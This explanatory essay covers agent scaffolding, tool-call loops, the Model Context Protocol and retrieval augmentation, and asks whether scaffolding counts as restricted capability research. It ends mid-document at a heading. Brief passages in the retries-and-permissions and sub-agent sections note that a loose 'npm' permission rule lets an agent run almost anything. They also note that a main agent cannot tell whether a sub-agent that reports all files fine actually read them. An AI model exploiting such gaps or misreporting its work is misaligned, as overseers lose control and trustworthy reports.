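# Agent Scaffolding and Tool-Use Frameworks: Capability Research or Software Engineering?

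## What agent scaffolding is and why research restrictions raise the question

Agent scaffolding is the software around a trained AI model that lets it run programs, search documents, keep notes and work through multi-step tasks. Programmers write it for customer service, accounting and, above all, programming. Some proposals to halt or slow AI development would restrict research as well as the training of large models, so anyone drafting such a rule has to decide whether it covers scaffolding.

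### The model and the software around it

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. The amount of calculation is called training compute, and for the largest models it requires data centres full of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then adjust the same parameters further, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for completed tasks.

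When the model is used, it computes output text from input text, and its parameters don't change. It therefore keeps nothing from one use to the next unless somebody puts it back into the input. The input can't exceed the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. The output is only text, so if a model writes "delete the old file", no file is deleted until another program acts on those words.

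That other program is the scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs the actions that the model's output requests and returns the results as new input. Engineers also call it a harness or a wrapper. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together in a loop towards a goal. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of the field, write this as a pair:

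$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{H}$ is the harness. An engineer can create a different agent by rewriting $\mathcal{H}$ without changing $\mathcal{M}$. Guo and colleagues use the word "agent" only for systems that adjust their actions as results come in, which excludes a single question to a chatbot and a script that runs the same steps regardless of the results.

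Suppose an online shop shows customers in Tokyo the wrong delivery day, and a programmer describes the problem in one line to a coding agent. The scaffold sends the model that description and a list of available functions, such as searching files, editing them and running tests. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to run a named function with given arguments. Here it might request a search for every file that mentions delivery dates. The scaffold runs the search and adds the matches to the model's input. In further rounds, the model uses tool calls to open a file, change the line that ignores time zones and run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the input and the model produces another edit. Once the tests pass, the model makes no more tool calls and the scaffold shows the programmer the altered code, all without any change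 to the model's parameters.

The shop may also keep a manual on how it stores dates. A scaffold can search that manual and place the relevant pages in the model's input before the model answers. This technique, called retrieval augmentation, lets a model draw on documents that its developers never used in training. Few teams write all of this code from scratch. Most start from an agent framework, a reusable library or program for building scaffolds.

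"Scaffolding" is a broad term. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared the same models under different scaffolds, include terminal access, search tools, and the management of memory and the context window. They also include majority voting over repeated answers and "skills" documents, which are written guidance on how to do a particular kind of task. A skills document need not contain any code, so anyone writing a rule about scaffolding would have to decide whether it covers instructions that a non-programmer could write.

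### How a limit on training becomes a limit on research

Proposals to restrain AI usually begin with training compute, because the chips are scarce and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. Compute is only one of the things that determine how good a model turns out, though. As a rough approximation, let $C$ be the compute that goes into a training run and $A$ the efficiency of the methods. The result depends on their product, the effective compute:

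$$E = A \times C$$

A treaty that caps $C$ leaves $A$ free to grow. If researchers doubled $A$ every year (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic), after three years a developer at the cap could train a model as good as one that would have needed eight times the cap under the old methods. Because this would weaken the cap, some draft agreements also restrict research on AI methods, either by monitoring it or by forbidding it.

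Scaffolding is hard to place in this scheme. A better scaffold does not make any training run cheaper, so strictly speaking it leaves $A$ unchanged. But it can produce a system that completes tasks the bare model fails, and a person who wants the task done may not be able to tell a better scaffold from a better model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scaffolds could become a new route to more capable AI, especially if AI systems start to design them. They also suggest that the field might soon settle on the best available designs and then stall, or that stronger models might build the tools they need as they go. They think it less likely that stronger models will make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, but call this a personal view because their data do not follow scaffolds over time.

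The case for restricting scaffolding depends on how much scaffolds can still improve. If they can improve a lot, a training freeze that ignores them would let capabilities keep growing for years. If they are near their ceiling, the remaining gains would be small and would end without intervention, so a rule against scaffolding would be a burden with little benefit. That burden would fall on a very different group from the one that trains large models, because writing a scaffold takes a laptop and an account with a model provider, while frontier training takes a company with billions to spend.

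### From a trained browser to everyday software

The earliest systems of this kind did involve training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of where it was and had to respond with one of a few commands: search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or stop. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of what it had already done. The surrounding software was what would now be called a scaffold. GPT-3 could not use it without further training, because it had not been trained on the format of the commands, so a ban on further training would have stopped the project at that point. The team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned the model on them, meaning that they trained the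 existing model further on this narrower set of examples.

Less than a year later, that step had become optional. In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) published *ReAct*, whose main experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with its parameters frozen. Instead of training the model, they put one to six worked examples in its input. Each was a transcript in which a person's written reasoning alternated with actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern. For factual questions, its only actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. On a text-based game and a simulated shopping site, the model needed only one or two examples to beat systems trained on a thousand or more task instances.

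*ReAct* is clearly research, even though its central method involved no training. But scaffolding research was never completely separate from training. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 transcripts in which the method had reached correct answers. Other researchers worked on training from the start, as in *Toolformer* (February 2023), subtitled "Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools".

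While the papers were coming out, the programmer Harrison Chase built the same ideas into LangChain, an open-source framework released as a side project on 24 October 2022 (Chase, 2024, *LangChain's Second Birthday*). *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* describes the first version as roughly 800 lines of Python, assembled from patterns common among people Chase met who were experimenting with language models. Its tagline was about connecting those models to outside sources of computation and data. That wording predated the term "agent", as LangChain later observed, but described essentially the same thing. ChatGPT came out a month after LangChain, and demand took off. By October 2025 Chase counted more than a million developers and 80 million downloads a month. Downloads overstate the number of people because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but even the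 number of developers is that of a trade rather than a research community.

AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, made the idea famous. The free program took a goal in ordinary language, split it into smaller tasks and worked through them with web searches and files, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as its model. Richards could not have altered GPT-4's parameters because he had no access to them. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, nonetheless said that the program "pushes the boundaries of what is possible with AI". Somebody who wanted to class scaffolding as capability research could cite this as a clear statement of intent, although enthusiasm on a project page is weak evidence of what a program can do.

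The next major development was much less exciting, but perhaps more important. Every link between a model and a company's data still needed its own custom code. On 25 November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published an open standard to replace those one-off links, described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A developer wraps a data source in a small program called a server, and any AI application that follows the protocol can then connect to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other common systems. Software firms have always written connectors like these, and writing one is clearly not a machine learning experiment, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to help the most advanced models give better and more relevant responses.

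In 2025, the companies that train the models released their own coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so one firm could now shape both the model and the harness. Guo and colleagues describe the whole period as moving through four phases, all of which still continue side by side: wording single prompts, choosing what goes into the context window, designing the entire harness, and training models to work as agents. In the last phase, the model and the harness develop together, which matters for any rule that relies on a clean break between training and use.

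By late 2026 agents had become a normal part of programming. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which had more than 30,000 respondents, 66% of those who used AI worked in coding agents, most often Claude Code or GitHub Copilot. GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, had a headline about developers building with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that more than 40% of that month's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

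These last figures measure the use of scaffolds, not the writing of them, but using a scaffold can involve writing part of it. A programmer who connects a coding agent to the company database, or writes a page of instructions for it, has added to the scaffold by the definition Gundlach and colleagues use, probably without thinking of it as AI development.

### Capability research or product engineering

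There are two answers to the drafter's question. One is that scaffolding is capability research, which here means work that lets AI systems do more, or do the same with fewer resources. On this view, the restriction was meant to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, and *ReAct* made a model more capable without changing its parameters. An exemption for scaffolding would also give laboratories a reason to move researchers there once they could no longer train models.

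On the other view, scaffolding is product engineering. Developers take a finished model as given, much as a web developer takes a database as given, and use ordinary programming to build something useful around it. LangChain began as one person's side project, and the Model Context Protocol is a standard for connectors. Treating such work as restricted research would put a large part of the software industry under supervision, even though the code doesn't change the model.

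People on the two sides can agree on every fact about how a scaffold works and still disagree about whether a rule should cover work based on what it achieves or on what the worker does. Drafters who choose results need a reason to exempt the shop's manual on dates, since it also helps an agent finish a job that it would otherwise botch. If they choose the activity instead, they have to accept that a laboratory under a training freeze could move its whole research staff to work on the harness and carry on.

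## How an agent loop and its tool calls work

An agent's basic mechanism is a loop that fits in nine lines of pseudocode. Only the third line runs a model.

```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + request
repeat up to max_rounds times:
    reply = model(context)
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool call: return reply
    if allowed(reply.call): result = run_in_sandbox(reply.call)
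    else:                   result = "call refused"
    context = context + result
return "stopped: round limit reached"
```

The other eight lines join pieces of text, check conditions and run programs. Programmers have used loops like this since the 1960s, when early interactive systems read a typed command, ran it, printed the result and waited for the next one. In an agent loop, the commands come from a model instead of a person.

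### One cycle

The context on the first line contains much more than the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles it. Codex sends general instructions, a list of tool descriptions and a series of messages. The messages cover which files and network connections the agent may use, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should carry.

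A tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Codex's main tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, a shortened version of its description looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
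    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "array", "description": "The command to execute"},
      "timeout_ms": {"description": "The timeout for the command"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

To run the tests for an online shop's delivery dates, the model would output a call like this one, where `pytest` is a widely used test program:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
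  "arguments": "{\"command\": [\"pytest\", \"tests/test_delivery.py\"]}",
  "call_id": "call_01"
}
```

So far the model has only produced text. The scaffold now checks that a tool called `shell` exists and that the arguments fit its description. If both checks pass, it runs the command and adds the output to the context under the same `call_id`, so that the model's next input pairs the result with the request. This is a remote procedure call, a technique programmers have used since the 1980s, in which one program sends another a function name and arguments and gets a result back.

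The command should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Many scaffolds share a container (a sealed-off software environment) with the files they work on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out that this puts the user's credentials next to the code the model writes, and that the whole run is lost if the container crashes. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the scaffold outside the container and records the session in an append-only log, a file where programs can add new entries but never change old ones. Databases have long used such logs to recover from crashes.

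The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool call. The scaffold treats that reply as the final answer, whether or not the work is done. Developers can also set limits to stop an agent from running too long. The toolkit documented in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets them cap the number of rounds and the money spent, but both caps are off by default. Anthropic considers that fine for a well-defined task but recommends a budget for agents in regular use, since a request like "improve this codebase" has no natural end.

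### Fixing a failing test

Suppose the shop's test for Tokyo deliveries fails and a programmer asks the agent to fix it. The table shows how the context grows, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The numbers are invented but plausible. "New tokens" includes both the model's output and what the scaffold adds.

| Round | Model's output | Text the scaffold adds | New tokens | Total |
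|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | Instructions, tool descriptions, the request | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | Call: run the delivery tests | Report of one failure, with the error trace | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 2 | Call: print the delivery code and its test | Both files in full | 6,000 | 13,500 |
| 3 | Call: replace the line that ignores time zones | Confirmation and the changed lines | 500 | 14,000 |
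| 4 | Call: run the tests again | Report that all tests pass | 500 | 14,500 |
| 5 | Short message that the test is fixed | Nothing, because the loop ends | 100 | 14,600 |

The repair takes up very little room. Most of the growth comes from reading two files, and an agent working on a real project may need to read dozens. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this agent just before it changed anything.

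The totals also understate the work. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the scaffold sends the entire context again each time. Over the five calls, the model receives 6,000 + 7,500 + 13,500 + 14,000 + 14,500 = 55,500 tokens of input, nearly four times the final length. In general, if the context starts at $P$ tokens and each round adds $d$, then $n$ calls send

$$nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

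tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With $P = 6{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}000$, fifty calls send 2.75 million tokens, although the last input is only 104,000 tokens long. After 97 rounds the context would fill a window of 200,000 tokens. This can easily happen in practice, since according to Bolin an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request.

Caching avoids much of the repeated computation. The provider's server stores its calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them, but only if the new input begins with exactly the same text. Codex therefore adds new information to the end of the context wherever it can. If the user switches to another folder halfway through, the scaffold appends a message with the new location and leaves the outdated one in place. The tools also have to stay in the same order. An early version of Codex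 listed connected tools inconsistently, which made the cache useless until the team found the bug. Caching doesn't free any space in the context window, because the old text still has to be there.

### mini-SWE-agent

A working agent needs little beyond the nine lines. In 2024, researchers at Princeton and Stanford built SWE-agent, a coding agent with special tools for viewing and editing files. They later wrote a much smaller agent, mini-SWE-agent, to find out how much of the original they could leave out. According to the project's description, *Mini SWE Agent*, the core agent is about 100 lines of Python, with a bit more for the connection to the model, the environment and the start-up script.

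mini-SWE-agent's only tool is bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems, so the model has to write a shell command to search, read or edit a file. The agent doesn't need the structured tool calls shown above. In the version that its *FAQ* describes, the scaffold extracts the command from a marked block in the model's reply, so it can work with practically any model that writes text. Schmid argues in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* that one tool can be enough because an agent can use a shell to combine Git, Python, a database and a compiler, and the designer doesn't have to predict every useful operation.

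Each step appends its messages to the history, a list that serves as both the log of the run and the model's next input. Nothing shortens this list, so a long enough task will reach the limit of the context window.

Each command also starts a fresh process. Older agents ran their commands in one shell that stayed open, so the scaffold had to infer when a command had finished, and a bad command could kill the shell. Separate processes avoid these problems, but a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The model has to put it at the start of every command, which mini-SWE-agent's developers say some models do without being asked. Separate processes also make sandboxing easy, because a user only has to replace the function that runs a command with one that runs it inside a container.

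The team says such a simple design works because models have improved, making much of the special tooling from 2024 unnecessary. This is a reason to expect some scaffolding work to lose its value even without a rule against it. The team also says that the design's limitations cause no problems in practice, but it bases this on SWE-bench, its own benchmark, in which an agent resolves issues from GitHub projects. An agent that works for days or handles customers' money needs features that a benchmark of code repairs doesn't test. SWE-bench now also runs a separate leaderboard on which every model gets the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

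Other engineers still see a use for special tools. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article about a small scaffold called Simple Strands Agent, describes how edits can go wrong. A model may request a change to a line of code that occurs in three places when only one of them is wrong, and a naive editing tool changes all three. The article's scaffold rejects such a request and prompts the model for more of the surrounding text. After each successful edit, it shows the model which lines changed. It also shortens long command output by cutting the middle, because the end often shows whether the command worked. None of this involves machine learning, but the engineers had to watch how models fail before they knew what to write.

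### Working within the context window

For long tasks, a scaffold has to control what stays in the context. The most direct method is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a summary once the history passes a certain length. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model wrote a summary that became the start of the new context. Codex now compacts automatically, through a service on OpenAI's servers that returns a shorter list of messages. One item in the list is encrypted, so the user can't read everything the model carries forward. In each cycle, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, first checks for actions that still await confirmation and, if there are none, handles compaction before it queries the model.

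Database engineers do something similar when they replace a long log of changes with a snapshot of the current state. Unlike that snapshot, which has to be exact, a model's summary can leave out something important. If the shop's programmer wrote "don't touch the payment code" in the first message and the summary omits it, the agent carries on without that instruction. Anthropic warns of this and advises developers to keep lasting rules somewhere else.

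A cruder remedy is to clear the context and start again. Anthropic's engineers added such resets because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated when a better model arrives.

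Developers can put lasting rules in a memory file. In Claude Code this is a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold includes in every request. The rules survive compaction and carry over to the next session, when the model would otherwise start with no knowledge of the project. The file works much like the configuration files that programs have long read at start-up, except that a program applies its settings mechanically and a model may fail to follow a written rule. The file also takes up space in every request, and if nobody updates it, the agent keeps receiving outdated rules. Developers can store complete records of past sessions in a database, which lets another machine load a session and continue it.

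A company might have hundreds of pages of procedures, far too many for a memory file. With skill documents, the scaffold gives the model only a short description of each document at the start of a session and adds the full text when the model requests it. Operating systems have long saved memory in the same way, by loading parts of a program only when it needs them. The method can fail if a description is poor. If the shop's guide to time zones is described only as "miscellaneous notes", the model has little reason to open it, however good the guide is. Claude Code also uses this method for tools, since the full descriptions of a few large toolsets can fill much of the context window before any work begins.

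Sub-agents save space in the main agent's context by working in a separate one. To start a sub-agent, the main agent makes a tool call, and the scaffold runs a second loop with a fresh context. The sub-agent gets its own instructions and the project's memory file but none of the earlier conversation, and only its final message goes back to the main agent. For example, a sub-agent could check forty files for mistakes with dates and return one paragraph. Many companies handle background work in a similar way, using a job queue in which a main program hands out tasks and separate workers return results.

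The isolation also has drawbacks. If the main agent's instructions omit the rule about the payment code, the sub-agent can't look it up in the conversation. And if the sub-agent reports in its paragraph that all forty files are fine, the main agent can't tell whether the sub-agent read them. Sub-agents can also multiply costs, so Anthropic counts their spending towards the main agent's budget and stops any still running in the background when that budget runs out.

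### Retries and permission checks

Tool calls often fail. If a network connection drops, the scaffold can repeat the call without showing the model the error. If the arguments are wrong, the same call will fail again, so the scaffold adds the error message to the context and the model can correct the call. Programmers have long written both kinds of error handling for ordinary network services, and they know that the main danger is repeating a request that has already succeeded. For example, a request to refund a customer may time out after the refund has gone through, and a second attempt then pays the customer twice. Retries also take time. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark with a time limit for each task, slow responses and retries used up the available time and left more tasks unsolved.

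The scaffold checks permissions before a call runs. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. Rules can also cover only some uses of a tool. In Claude Code, for example, the rule `Bash(npm *)` covers only shell commands that begin with `npm`, a program for managing JavaScript projects. Operating systems have used similar lists of rules to control access to files for decades. When the scaffold refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. A poorly written rule can allow more than the developer intended. The `npm` program can run any script that a project's settings define, so an agent that may also edit those settings can run almost anything.

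A more basic problem with human approval is that people stop reading the requests. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Most of those are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the number alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has just approved thirty requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

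On most of its individual and team plans, Anthropic now uses a separate model to make these decisions by classifying each action as safe or unsafe. The company found that this did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though manual review by tired users is a weak baseline. The change also makes a scaffold harder to describe as ordinary code around a model, since one of its safety checks is now a trained model too.

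### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to outside services, such as a customer database or a calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how the protocol splits this work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the agent application. For each outside service, it creates a client that talks to exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host, so a calendar server receives only what it needs to answer a request about the calendar.

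The messages use JSON-RPC, an existing format for remote procedure calls. A client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the names, descriptions and arguments of its tools. The scaffold copies these into the model's input alongside the built-in tools. When the model's output calls one of the server's tools, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the scaffold adds the reply to the context. The model doesn't handle the protocol. In Codex, for example, a tool from a weather server appears as another function with a long name.

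A shared format for errors is useful because the model can recover from some of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. The specification recommends passing execution errors to the model with enough detail to correct the call. Its example message for the departure date states that the date must be in the future and includes today's date, which the model might not otherwise know.

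The protocol's designers made a fundamental change to how it handles requests in July 2026. Before then, a server opened a session with each client and gave it an identification number. The *2026-07-28 release candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that this tied the client to the machine that had issued the number. Under the new version, every request contains all the information needed to answer it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever one is free. Most websites already work this way. Nick Cooper, one of the protocol's maintainers, says in the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that the protocol now draws on "lessons from decades of web protocol design". By then, its main toolkits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

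Without sessions, a server needs another way to connect one call to the next. Suppose an agent is filling a shopping basket. The first call creates the basket and returns a label such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to include in every later call. The server stores the basket's contents and looks them up by that label. This design depends on the label staying in the agent's context. If compaction removes it, the basket still exists but the agent can no longer find it. For long jobs, an extension called Tasks lets the client check periodically whether the work has finished, as programs do with a job queue.

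The protocol leaves much of the safety to the people who use it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does require clients to treat the labels that a server attaches to its tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. A server could, for instance, mark a tool that deletes files as "read-only". Claude Code uses the read-only label to choose which outside tools it can safely run at the same time.

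## How retrieval augmentation works and where it involves training

Most programmers who use retrieval augmentation, such as a search of the shop's manual before the model answers, change neither the search engine nor the model. But the paper that gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), describes training both the model and part of the search engine. A rule about AI research that used the name would therefore cover both a training experiment and a company help desk that uses an unmodified model.

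### From a question to a passage

Suppose the online shop's manual runs to 400 pages and a customer asks when a parcel will reach Tokyo. Before any question arrives, a program splits the manual into passages. An embedding model, a fairly small neural network trained earlier, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the program stores them all in an index. When the customer asks a question, the embedding model turns it into an embedding too. The index returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, the scaffold copies the best few into the language model's input, and the model writes an answer.

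*Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes a standard version of retrieval augmentation on Amazon's cloud service. Each passage is 300 tokens long and overlaps its neighbour by 20%, so a boundary is less likely to cut a rule in half. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the search returns at most five passages.

The usual measure of closeness is the dot product. The program multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

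$$s(x, z) = \sum_i q_i(x)\, d_i(z)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the embedding of the question $x$ and $d(z)$ is the embedding of a passage $z$. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, where the first stands for shipping to Japan and the second for dates, the question might be (2, 1):

| Passage in the manual | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How delivery dates work for overseas orders | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 |
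| Which carriers serve Japan | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 |
| When the office closes for holidays | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 |

If the scaffold has room for two passages, it drops the one about holidays. In a real embedding, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. Many systems scale every list to the same magnitude before comparing them, because otherwise a passage could score well just for having large numbers.

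### An agent with a keyword search

An agent can search text without embeddings. Grep, a program from the 1970s, prints every line of a file that matches a given pattern, and an agent with a shell can run it repeatedly. If a search for "parcel" finds nothing because the manual always uses "shipment", the model can try another word, or list the files and open a likely one. The keyword tool in *A-RAG* (2026) has a written instruction to search for one to three specific words, with "the person who invented the telephone" as its example of a bad query.

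Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared keyword and vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using five models in ten combinations of model and scaffold. Keyword search scored higher in all ten, by between 1.7 and 23.3 percentage points, when the results went straight into the model's context, but vector search scored higher in five of the ten when the scaffold wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open. The questions favored keyword search, because many of the answers were exact dates or counts that a literal search can find. The researchers' own scaffold also started every run with 15 passages from a vector search, so even its keyword runs used some vector search.

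The choice seems to matter even less for code. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gave one fixed Qwen model four different ways of searching, including an ordinary shell, and the rates of exactly correct answers differed by only about 0.04. The agent's main difficulty was choosing the right file among the candidates it had found. The samples were small (30 and 96 queries), but if the result holds more widely, a ban on research into better embedding models would hardly slow coding agents.

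### Versions that train the model

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected BART, a text-writing model with 400 million parameters, to an index of Wikipedia. They cut the encyclopedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The main version of their system computes the probability of an answer like this:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

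Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ is one of the $k$ passages that the search ranks highest. The first factor, $p(z \mid x)$, is the weight that the search component gives to a passage. It is proportional to $e^{s(x,z)}$, so a higher dot product means a larger weight. The second factor, $p(y \mid x, z)$, is the probability that the language model writes $y$ given the question and that one passage.

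In the shop example, the two remaining passages scored 3 and 2, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the model would write the correct date with probability 0.9 after the passage on delivery dates and 0.2 after the passage on carriers. The total probability is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71.

Training raises this total for questions with known answers. It can make the model better at using a passage or shift weight towards the passages that help. Lewis and colleagues did both at once by training BART and the query encoder, the network that turns a question into an embedding. They did not train the document encoder, because any change to it would have meant recomputing the embeddings of all 21 million passages.

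The second kind of training helped on some tasks but not others. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.0% of the time with a trained query encoder, 41.2% with a frozen one, and 31.8% with a standard keyword method called BM25. On a fact-checking task, however, BM25 did slightly better than the trained encoder. The team trained the language model in all of these tests, so none of them corresponds to a product that trains nothing.

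Lewis and colleagues could update the trained system's knowledge without further training. They built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asked about 82 leadership posts that had changed hands in between. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index, but only 12% of them with the 2018 index. A developer under a training freeze could likewise keep a model's knowledge up to date by replacing the documents.

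DeepMind's RETRO made retrieval part of the model itself (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*). The model handles text in chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, a frozen search component finds similar chunks in a database of up to about two trillion tokens, and extra layers inside the model use them to predict what comes next. The team usually trained the whole model, including these layers, from scratch. On the Pile, a large collection of test texts, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. The team showed that some of its gains on other tests came from overlap between the test texts and the database. Even so, RETRO is clearly research on training better models with fewer resources, which a cap on training compute would still allow.

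The team also found a method that needs less training. They froze all the parameters of a finished model, added the new layers and trained only those. For a model with seven billion parameters, the new layers made up less than 10% of the weights, and training them took 3% as many text sequences as the original training. With retrieval switched off, the model performed exactly as before. A rule that covers only changes to a model's parameters would be hard to apply here, because the team trained a better model without changing any of the original parameters.

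Most products do none of this. Sen and colleagues note that current systems typically use embedding models that someone else has trained. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), for example, describes a system whose developers uploaded their documents to a store run by OpenAI and searched them through OpenAI's service, partly to save engineering work. Products like this usually put all the retrieved passages into one input and let the model write one answer, so the sum in the 2020 paper does not describe them.

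| Version | Search component | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| RAG as Lewis and colleagues built it | Query encoder trained, document encoder fixed | Trained |
| RETRO from scratch (Borgeaud and colleagues) | Fixed | Trained, with retrieval layers |
| RETRO added to a finished model | Fixed | Old parameters fixed, new layers trained |
| Typical product with vector search | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agent with grep | Has no parameters | Fixed |

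A company can also fine-tune an embedding model on its own documents. This changes the parameters of the embedding model, which can only produce lists of numbers. Someone drafting a rule that permits this has to specify which model's parameters the rule covers.

### How much search adds

Search helps a lot with facts that a model doesn't remember. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 multiple-choice questions about 116 occupations, based on documents from regulators and professional bodies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded, scored between 59% and 62% from memory. With a basic web search, the leading models reached 78–80%. When the models wrote their own answers, search raised scores from 51–54% to 71–73%. One question was about what flight attendants at the airline GoJet earn for boarding a delayed flight a second time. Few models will have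 memorised that, but a model with web search can find the union contract.

The questions probably overstate what search adds in everyday use, because the team excluded any that three smaller models could all answer from memory. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) separated facts the models already knew from facts they lacked. On the known facts, the models scored 98.5–99.5% without search, so search could add almost nothing. On the facts they lacked, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% with search, while no model scored above 39% without it. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing from search.

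Scores without search also depend on how readily a model guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 factual questions, originally gave the model each question without further instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them. In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction to guess, and the average refusal rate across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. A comparison that lets the model abstain without search can therefore overstate how much search helps, because the model might have guessed some of the answers.

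A more recent experiment separates a single search from an agent that keeps searching. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the way the tiny magnetic moments of the atoms line up and how that pattern repeats through the crystal. They ran each material six times under each of three conditions and graded the answers from 0 to 1:

| What the model could use | Score |
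|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.548 |
| Abstracts from one fixed search | 0.676 |
| An agent that searched repeatedly and read full papers | 0.839 |

With a single search, the model usually found the right kind of order, but 85% of its answers didn't describe how the pattern repeats. The agent could look for such details in the full papers. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so all of the difference came from the software and the documents it supplied. The grading favoured search somewhat, since 15% of the score depended on citations, which a model working from memory can't check. A model that remembers more of the physics literature would presumably gain less from search.

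Models don't always use the search tools they are given. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of one group of questions about things that had changed, but at a high effort setting it searched on 97.5% of them. Models can also search and then read too little. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27.0 to 42.1 points. But when open models answered sports questions from the short previews in the search results, 20.2% of their answers were out of date. The figure was 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened, though that rests on only 48 answers.

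### A bank's manual behind a search tool

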